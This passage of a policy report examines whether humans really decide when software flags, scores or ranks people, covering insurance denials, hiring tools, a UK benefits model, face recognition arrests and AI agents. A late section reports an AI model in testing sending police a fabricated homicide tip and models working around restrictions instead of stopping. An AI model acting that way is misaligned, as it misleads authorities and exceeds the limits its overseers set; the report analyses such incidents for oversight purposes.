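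Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used a flawed AI program, nH Predict, to deny care to older people on its Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the federal insurance for over-65s (Payerchin, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that staff decide on coverage by applying Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

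In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. The plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians made coverage decisions. The court can therefore examine who really made them without applying any law on automated decisions.

The families' best-known figure is weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports their allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Social media posts have presented this as a 90% error rate for the AI. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 10,000 patients were denied care and 20 appealed, 18 successful appeals would be very weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. People with the strongest cases are probably more likely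 to appeal, although many with good cases may be too ill to try.

Evidence about how closely staff followed the predictions would be more useful. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If managers applied that target to each patient, staff could depart from a predicted stay of 17 days by only about four hours, and it would be hard to defend calling the prediction a "guide". If the target applied only to the average across many patients, staff could still have departed from the prediction in individual cases.

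The court has not settled this. In late September, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, described the case as still under way in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, which could show how often staff overrode the predicted date and what happened to those who did.

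### Mobley v. Workday

Recruiters usually have time to read only some of the applications for a job. Suppose 400 people apply, software sorts them by how well they match the advertisement, and the recruiter reads the first 30 and hires one of them. The other 370 are rejected, although neither the software nor the recruiter decided that they were unsuitable.

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its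 software.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring their age discrimination claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss the claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The plaintiffs now also want to represent applicants nationwide who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability.

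Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", in a filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that the case lumps together three different features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider again. Two companies built the features using different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

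The argument about configuration is stronger than the argument about decisions. A recruiter who reads all 400 applications may barely be influenced by their order, while one who stops at 30 has in effect let the software reject the rest. The same product could therefore be harmless at one employer and exclude people at another, which makes a single trial for all of them difficult. But Workday may still be responsible where its ranking determined which applications recruiters read.

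Evidence is missing partly because of how the software works. Applicants see a rejection but not a score, and they can't tell whether the employer had switched the feature on. Records of which applications recruiters opened, and how far down the list they went, would show much more about whether rejections came from recruiters' judgment or the software's ranking.

On 9 March 2027, the judge is due to hear Workday's request to break up the group of applicants suing over age discrimination, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). If the request succeeds, applicants may have to sue one by one, or pursue employers who could in turn blame the software. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminated. A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 stops employers in that state from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

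## Testing whether the human reviewer makes the decision

HMRC, UnitedHealth and ACC all say that their staff, not software, make the decisions. An assessor can test that claim by asking what the same reviewer would have done with the same file without the software's output. The reviewer is making the decision if the result would nearly always have been the same, but if it would often have been different, the software partly determines the outcome, even when a person signs the decision letter.

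### A test in three steps

The first step needs only documents and interviews. The assessor checks whether the reviewer is in a position to disagree, which depends on four things:

- Time. If three reviewers handle 210 flagged claims in a seven-hour day, each claim gets six minutes. Nobody can review a file in six minutes if it takes twenty to read.
- Information. A reviewer who sees only the flag and the data behind it can check the software's arithmetic but has no way to find out that the data is wrong. She needs the original documents, or a conversation with the person.
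- Authority. She must be able to clear the person herself. If clearing needs a supervisor's approval and suspending doesn't, the procedure favours suspension.
- Incentives. A reviewer who clears a fraudster may have to explain herself later, while one who suspends an honest claimant may never hear about it. Targets can add to this pressure.

Laws on meaningful human involvement cover several of the same things. But a reviewer can have all four and still go along with the flag out of habit, so the assessor also has to look at what reviewers do.

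The second step is to measure how often reviewers overrule the software, which most offices can do from their logs. The rate is weak evidence that reviewers are independent unless the office also knows how many flags were wrong, though many offices offer it as proof.

Reviewers who catch every wrong flag can have the same overruling rate as reviewers who catch none. Suppose the software in each of three offices flags 1,000 claims, and the reviewers in each overrule 100 of the flags, or 10%. In the first office, 100 flags were wrong and the reviewers overruled all of them. In the second, 400 were wrong and the reviewers overruled only 100 of them, so 300 honest people lost their payments. In the third, 100 were wrong, but the reviewers overruled 100 correct flags and let every wrong one stand.

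A high override rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers may be careful or the software may be so poor that even careless reviewers notice its mistakes. The rate becomes informative when someone independently rechecks a sample of the flags, including those the reviewers accepted. Changes in the rate over time are also useful. If a data fault makes the software worse for a month and reviewers overrule it no more often than before, they probably aren't checking.

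The third step is an experiment in which an office takes 1,000 flagged claims, randomly chooses 500 to show reviewers with the flag, and hides the flag on the other 500. Suppose reviewers suspend 150 claims in the first group (30%) and 90 in the second (18%). Seeing the flag then accounts for 12 percentage points, or 60 extra suspensions. With groups of this size, the true effect probably lies between about 7 and 17 points. With only 50 claims in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

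The office has to hide anything that reveals the flag, such as a high-priority marker or a pre-written question like the one ACC sends with its HICO alerts. If it can't safely experiment on live claims, it can use copies of closed files. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so a good result on closed files may overstate how carefully they review live claims.

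The 12 points measure the flag's influence, which may be good or bad. To tell which, an independent team would have to establish which suspensions were right. Suppose it finds that 100 of the 150 suspensions in the first group were right, and 80 of the 90 in the second. Showing the flag then led reviewers to suspend 20 more ineligible people, but also 40 more eligible ones.

The 12 points measure only how much a flag influences the reviewer. The software also selected all 1,000 claims for review, and if the office would otherwise have paid them without a check, the 90 suspensions in the second group depended on the software too. Only a comparison with claims chosen at random can measure the effect of this selection.

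### What experiments on reviewers have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Experimental results differ on how well people resist it, and much of the difference seems to come from what the reviewers could know.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending choices with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though participants' own prejudices still affected them. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's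 interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the shown-and-hidden test. The researchers asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races whose CVs were of similar quality. Without an AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of choices in the most biased conditions. They had less at stake, though, than a recruiter filling a real job.

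Expertise and training don't reliably stop reviewers from following wrong advice from an AI system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

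The best evidence that reviewers don't simply follow the software comes from real decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county gave them software that showed a risk score for each report. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores, but nobody knew this at the time. The researchers later worked out the correct scores. Staff had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so it did influence them, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even where overriding the software required a supervisor's approval.

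This was an accident in one county, not a randomised trial, and it doesn't show that staff caught every wrong score. But it is consistent with the experiments, because the reviewers had different information. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could see when a score left out part of the family's history. The recruiters and bankers had nothing comparable to check a recommendation against. A recommendation to prefer one of two qualified applicants doesn't look wrong in a single case, because the bias appears only across hundreds of cases.

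Review therefore has a fair chance of catching errors when the reviewer has her own source of information, when the error is visible in the individual case, and when disagreeing has few drawbacks for her. It is a poor safeguard against bias that is slight in each case, because someone has to look for that in the totals. Making reviewers commit to a view before they see the output can also help. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, although participants liked them least.

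Few agencies seem to test whether the human reviewer makes the decision before they buy a tool. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that people working under pressure will predictably rely too much on a risk score, and that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how staff use them as well as whether the model is accurate.

### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit can wait more than a month for their first payment, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offers them a repayable advance. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has scored requests for these advances before DWP pays them. A DWP employee examines each high-scoring request and approves or refuses it.

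This is a hard case because DWP has done what the experiments recommend. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the employee doesn't see the score or know that the model sent the request. DWP also mixes in requests that the model rated low-risk. Reviewers are in effect always in the group that can't see the flag, so it is unlikely to influence them if the procedure works as described.

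How well the disguise works depends on what proportion of the requests in the queue come from the model's high-risk group. If it were 95 in every 100, staff would soon learn to suspect any request in the queue. DWP doesn't publish the proportion. Its December 2025 transparency record, *DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the scale of use and most details of the data, on the grounds that publishing them could help fraudsters.

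Hiding the score also doesn't change who is selected. DWP normally pays a request the same day unless a fraud control selects it, so only people selected by the model or another control have to satisfy an employee before they are paid. The fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025 shows who these people are. In the table, 1 means that a group is as likely to be selected as the group it is compared with.

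| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral by the model | Chance that staff refuse a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

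The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff then refused the older group's requests much less often. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff refused referred requests from both groups at about the same rate. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to be checked and then approved.

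DWP treats a result as good when both figures fall on the same side of 1, but that test is too easy to pass. DWP classes the result for couples as good because both figures are below 1, although the model referred couples nearly as often as single people and staff refused them only about a quarter as often. DWP accepted, however, that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

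DWP's data had too few answers to test for disparities by race, sex or disability. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, also found disparities but didn't mention automation bias, and that DWP didn't answer when asked whether it had assessed automation bias. DWP does hide the scores from reviewers, which partly answers that question.

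In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, the watchdog for EU nationals' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry after seeing classified information that satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the gap. Amsterdam's welfare model also left out nationality, yet in tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

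The burden of a check on an honest applicant looks modest, since half of those whom the model referred and staff approved had their money within a day. But that median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out people who gave up. The National Audit Office adds in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims.

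### What the 7,000 refusals show

In December 2025 DWP's most senior official told MPs that over three years staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high-risk, which directly saved less than £5.0 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The saving is at most about £700 per refusal, and a small part of the fall in advances fraud that DWP credits to its controls as a whole. Trendall calculates that the refusals amount to less than 0.2% of the advances paid out each year, and reports that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

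In the 7,000 refusals, staff agreed with the model. Calculating how often they overruled it requires the total number of requests it referred, which DWP withholds. Staff would have approved half of the referred requests if there were 14,000, and nine in ten if there were 70,000. In the second case, 63,000 people would have gone through an unnecessary check.

Neither figure would show whether the refusals were right. DWP counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses to pay, so a missing document could be mistaken for fraud, as in other benefit checks. DWP is therefore judging the model's accuracy by its reviewers' decisions, and it doesn't report how accurate those are.

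DWP's main claim for the model is that it is about three times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random sample. The published method doesn't explain the precise figure, which is 2.9. DWP says that the sample combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the model could be at most twice as effective, because the sample's fraud rate would be half that of the high-risk group even if every low-risk request were genuine. DWP may have weighted the sample to represent all requests, or drawn the same fraction from each group. Either would explain the figure, but an assessor should ask DWP how it was calculated.

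DWP's answers to Parliament need the same close reading. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with its other accounts, because the model refers requests to an employee who checks them before payment. But by answering only about direct referrals, DWP left out the one system for which it has such figures.

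According to Trendall, DWP planned to report on the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP sent MPs a letter about that assessment in July 2026. The table shows the model's disparities before retraining.

### Whether Foxglove examined the same model

Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, is often the source for the claim that DWP caseworkers don't see risk scores. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports on a three-year investigation with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Foxglove found that caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases without the scores, and it could not prove that the algorithm made any decision about a claim. The piece does not name the algorithm.

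The investigation began in 2021 with a different target, an algorithm that Foxglove originally called the "General Matching Service". *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of DWP's answers to freedom of information requests, describes that service as looking into mismatches in claimants' records. It treats the advances model separately, as a system that scores risk.

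Foxglove's eventual findings fit the advances model better. DWP describes the same safeguards for that model, hidden scores and a mixed queue, and in July 2025 called it the only machine-learning model it was using at scale. But Foxglove writes that the algorithm scores each person who claims a benefit and that a human reviews every case, whereas the advances model scores only requests for advances, many of which DWP approves automatically. DWP had also been piloting four other scoring models, which may have had the same safeguards.

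Foxglove was probably describing the advances model loosely, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. An assessor can rely on DWP's own documents for the hidden scores, but Foxglove's account isn't independent confirmation because it quotes DWP. Currie and Spring's evidence that caseworkers unknowingly receive random cases also comes from DWP's replies. Nobody outside the department appears to have published a test of whether staff can guess which requests the model sent.

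The accounts agree that staff decide without seeing the score, but they disagree about what this implies. Foxglove concludes that the algorithm doesn't appear to control investigations. If Foxglove means the advances model, this conclusion is too strong, because that model determines which requests staff examine before payment.

DWP is also testing a model on existing Universal Credit claims, and again says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The same questions apply to this model. DWP could hide the score from these reviewers too, and publish how many of the selected claims turn out to be correct.

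### When police treat a face recognition match as more than a lead

Police officers who use face recognition, by contrast, see the software's output and know where it came from, and it often gives them their only suspect. The software compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licence photos and returns the most similar faces. American police departments that use it generally instruct officers to treat a match as a lead that they must support with other evidence before an arrest. In 2020 Detroit's police chief said that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used alone.

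Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) made the first such case widely known. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, after software matched a blurry image of the thief with his old licence photo. A detective had put that photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video picked it out. Nobody had checked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

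Later cases repeat the pattern:

- In 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The detective's application for the warrant referred to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition, so the judge couldn't question the match.
- In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.
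- In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. His phone's location data put him miles away at the time.
- Also in 2025, Angela Lipps of Tennessee went to jail for more than five months over bank fraud in North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had been at home in Tennessee.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It identified eight wrongful arrests and concluded that police could have ruled out most of those suspects with basic work such as checking alibis.

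Officers sometimes did include a human check. Woodruff's accuser picked her out of a line-up, and the victim in the Trevis Williams case picked him out of one too. But face recognition searches a huge number of photos for someone who looks like the culprit, so when it is wrong, it tends to produce an innocent lookalike. A witness who then sees that person's photo beside five that look less like the culprit is likely to choose it. The witness seems to confirm the match but is repeating the same comparison of faces. Useful confirmation has to come from something other than appearance, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a receipt.

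Under the June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or hold a photo line-up based on a match alone. They must first have independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to train officers and audit its cases back to 2017.

Maryland has gone further by putting limits in state law. Since October 2024, police there can use face recognition only for listed serious crimes, and a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Officers also need independently obtained evidence. The law will protect people less if courts accept a line-up built around the match as independent evidence.

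When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Two reviewers will catch more careless mistakes than one, but if they only compare the same two photos, they may both be fooled by the same resemblance.

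Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known arrests, because most came to light through people who found a lawyer and learned that police had used the software. Police departments could produce much better figures by recording every search, the officer's reason for pursuing or dropping each lead, and the evidence they had before the arrest. Defence lawyers would also need to see these records, because a suspect who doesn't know about the match can't point out that it was the only reason police came to his door.

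## AI agents that act before anyone makes a decision

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through other software, with little or no approval of each step. Face recognition software returns a photo for a detective to act on, but an agent can act on its own output. By the time a person opens the case, the agent may have restricted an account, written to the customer and changed the notes that the person is about to read.

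### How one instruction becomes many steps

Most agents run a language model in a loop. The model receives an instruction, such as "resolve this fraud alert under the bank's policy", and a list of tools. Tools are actions the model can take through other software, such as searching an account, sending a message or changing a setting. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input before it chooses again. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or steps.

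In older case-handling software, a designer set the order of the steps, and an assessor could check it on a flowchart before anyone used the system. An agent's steps aren't set until it runs, so two customers with the same alert may go through different ones. The assessor therefore needs logs of real cases as well as the design documents. Binns and Veale found it unclear which stage of a partly automated process counts as the decision, and this is harder to settle for an agent because its stages can't be listed in advance.

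An agent's own notes also become evidence for its later steps. Suppose it reads an account and writes "payment inconsistent with customer profile". When it then considers placing a hold on the account, that note is in the file and looks like a finding, even if it was a guess.

### A fraud alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a mobile hairdresser receives £2,400 from her brother in Canada, her share of the sale of their late father's boat. Her bank's fraud software raises an alert, and the bank assigns the alert to an AI agent instead of a human analyst.

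| When | What the agent does | What the bank could call it | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:02 | Reads a year of transactions and notes that the payment is unusual | Gathering information | None yet |
| 9:03 | Creates a request for proof of where the money came from, due in seven days | Asking a question | She will have to find documents |
| 9:04 | Places a hold on the account until the proof arrives | Protecting funds | Her card stops working and the banking app locks |
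| 9:05 | Sends the request to her inbox in the app | Keeping her informed | She can't open the message |
| The next Monday | Finds no reply, records "no response" and closes the case | Administration | The hold stays, and no analyst has the case in a queue |

Nobody has refused her anything, and the bank could describe every step as preparation or routine. The hold is due to end when her documents arrive, but it has locked her out of the app that contains the request for them. If she phones, the call centre will see "closed, no response" and may conclude that she ignored the bank.

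Closing the case made the hold on her card indefinite, because it removed the last reason for a person to look at it. The hold itself seems more like a decision, since it stops her card within minutes, but the bank could defend a hold that an analyst reviews the same afternoon. Few banks would consider closing a case to be an action they take against a customer.

An employee asked to approve the steps one at a time might well have approved all five. She would have seen the problem only if she had asked what the customer could still do afterwards, such as pay rent, read messages or object. An assessor can ask the same question about a sample of the agent's closed cases. A tired analyst could also lock one customer out this way, but an agent may do it to every customer whose alert triggers the same steps.

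### Twenty steps at 99% accuracy

A vendor might say that its agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If a case takes 20 steps and errors in different steps are independent, the agent would get all 20 right in about 82% of cases (0.99^20). About 182 of every 1,000 cases would contain at least one error. To get 99% of cases entirely right, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

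Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because an agent's mistakes tend to be connected. If it opens the wrong customer's record in step two, most of what follows will be wrong too. Errors are then concentrated in fewer cases, so more cases have none. With 99% accuracy at each step, the share of cases with no errors could range from 80%, if no case had more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fell in the same cases. The 82% is therefore close to the worst possible result for that level of accuracy.

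Bunching can still be bad for the people whose cases go wrong. They may have something in common, such as a name that the bank's systems spell in two ways, and the agent may fail them every time.

The calculation also treats all errors alike. An agent can notice a failed search and repeat it, and a spelling mistake in an internal note matters much less than a hold on the wrong account. Measuring accuracy at each step can also miss the harm. If the bank's policy allowed every step in the hairdresser's case, an auditor checking each step would mark all five correct. A vendor should therefore measure how often whole cases end as they should, and count the customers who lost access to their money although nothing was wrong.

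### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an AI agent set off a process outside the organisation running it. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller AI models, by having it invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. It filled in the tip form, indicating that it might know something about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

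Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The tip also included a request for the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

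Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. On a literal reading, the model broke none of these rules, and the empty contact fields were consistent with the ban on entering personal data. A list of forbidden actions has the same weakness as approving an agent's steps one by one, because each action can be permitted even when nobody would have allowed the result.

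The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them about it. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator.

Anthropic did not notice the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though these dates put the delay at nearly twelve weeks.

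The delay in detection is probably the more useful warning for organisations that use agents. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed came from a review of transcripts that began in July. The reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, where the models were not supposed to have internet access, and only later turned to tests where access was intended. A bank that logs everything its agent does could likewise take months to discover that a customer has been locked out if nobody reads the logs.

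Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. In another case, according to Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. But it said that in the case of the police tip, the model seemed to have been producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone, though further analysis might change that view.

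The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such actions. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also built software that blocked all the described cases when tested on them. That test is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how the software will handle actions nobody has seen yet.

The police department met Anthropic's representatives and said that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The department found no sign of a breach of its own systems, but considered it no less serious that an AI system had presented "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

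A tip is meant to prompt someone else to act and is not itself a decision. If this one had reached a detective, she might have gone back to the street to look for witnesses or spent an afternoon trying to trace the sender. Her work would have been the same whether or not the model meant to deceive her. The tip named nobody, so it seems unlikely that it could have led directly to an arrest. Arrests after mistaken face recognition matches suggest that an invented name or description would have been much more dangerous.

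The incident came from an unusual test in which the model had to find something to do on randomly chosen pages, and most organisations would give an agent a narrower job. It does not show that agents are already sending innocent people to jail, or even that this tip wasted a detective's time. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour, so nobody outside the company can calculate how common the behaviour is.

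The spam mark is also only partly reassuring. It is unclear what triggered it, and if it was the empty contact fields, an invented phone number might have got the tip through. The safeguard that worked was the recipient's, and nobody had warned the recipient about the test. A benefits office that accepts anonymous fraud reports may need to consider whether its own form would catch a similar tip before an official opened a check on a claimant.

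### The EU draft's rule for combined systems

Under the EU AI Act, a provider could try to present each of an agent's steps as a separate, harmless tool. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses this by treating several AI systems as one when they form part of a larger system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A component that would qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption on its own loses it if the whole system influences key aspects of a decision in a listed high-risk use. The draft applies the same approach to agents whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

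Paragraph 76 allows exemptions for parts that are "genuinely separable". A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt, as long as it doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of someone's case.

A benefits agency could run the hairdresser's five steps on housing benefit claims. Software that only requests missing documents might count as performing a narrow procedural task. If it were part of an agent that also suspends claims and closes them when nobody replies, it would be high-risk along with the rest of the agent. The case for exemption is stronger for a scanner that turns all the agency's post into text, whether or not the agent uses that text.

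Few parts of an agent are likely to be as separable as the scanner, because the model usually bases each step on text that includes the result of the previous one. Even a tool that removes duplicate documents could affect the outcome. If it mistakes a claimant's May payslip for a second copy of her April one, the agent will record that she failed to send the May payslip.

Paragraph 90 may be stricter still. It denies the exemption to a component of a larger system that materially influences a decision in a high-risk use, and also to any component of "complex interconnected systems", a term it applies to agents. Read literally, the second half would exclude every component of any agent, including parts that could be exempt under paragraph 76. The sentence cites paragraph 72, which concerns the evaluation of natural persons, not agents. The Commission probably meant paragraph 75, in which case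 the narrower reading is better. A provider who wants an exemption for a translation tool inside an agent needs the final guidelines to settle this.

Combining the five steps doesn't help the hairdresser herself, because her bank's agent detects financial fraud, which the Act doesn't count as a high-risk use. The rule stops a provider from splitting up a listed high-risk purpose, but it doesn't make an unlisted purpose high-risk.

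### Agents without a listed purpose

General-purpose agents are harder to classify under the Act. Classification under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider sets before selling the system, but an agent's user chooses its task later, by typing an instruction.

Suppose a council buys an office agent to manage email and calendars. A housing officer with 300 unread applications tells it to "sort out the backlog and chase anything that's missing". The agent reads the applications, puts the ones that look simplest at the top, asks 90 people for more documents and archives those who don't reply. It has ranked people who need help with their rent, which is a high-risk use if the provider intends the system to be used that way.

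The draft's rules on broadly marketed products, and on deployers that change a system's purpose, may cover some of this. But here one officer changed the purpose with a one-sentence instruction, perhaps without realising it, and her managers may never find out. She also didn't ask for the ranking, which the agent made in order to finish the job.

The Philadelphia tip is a more extreme example. Anthropic hadn't intended the model to contact the police, and the model reached the site by chance. Nobody could have anticipated that by classifying the model according to its intended purpose, even if EU law had applied to the test. Limits on what an agent can do, whatever its purpose, are more likely to prevent such actions.

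### How the UK and Singapore approach agents

In January 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) each published a document on AI agents, neither of which gives customers new rights. The ICO's is a report on emerging technology, not formal guidance, and explains how existing data protection law may apply. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary.

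The ICO is mainly concerned with who is responsible for personal data and why an agent is using it. Organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, even when several companies supply the parts. The ICO expects agents to increase automated decision-making, and warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. The council's instruction to "sort out the backlog" is an example of that risk. In the hairdresser's case, the bank would have to consider whether the hold was a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, which again raises the question of which step was the decision.

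IMDA focuses more on actions. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it, and to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends testing, continued monitoring and training for the people who use agents. This approach can catch a harmful step even if nobody calls it a decision. In the Philadelphia test, a rule that let the model read pages but required approval to submit anything would have stopped the tip.

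A hold looks reversible because the bank can lift it at any time, so a checkpoint that covers only irreversible actions might let the bank's agent place one. But the hairdresser misses rent in the meantime, and that is harder to undo. The bank would do better to require approval before the agent cuts off someone's money or closes a case while a restriction is still in place.

Restricting an agent's tools works only if it also blocks other ways of doing the same thing. If the bank removed the "hold" tool but let the agent change payment limits, the agent could set the hairdresser's limit to zero. The persistence Anthropic described makes this a realistic concern.

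More checkpoints can also make each one less useful. IMDA itself warns about automation bias, and an employee who approves 400 agent actions a day will probably stop reading most of them. Two approvals per case may protect a customer better than twenty if each one plainly states what she will no longer be able to do.

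## Choosing a definition of "decision" for oversight

A bank that makes its AI agent ask for approval before closing a case has to choose which steps are serious enough to need it. Anyone writing an oversight rule for flags, scores and rankings has the same problem, because the rule's definition of a decision determines who gets a notice, an explanation or a review. Five definitions are worth comparing:

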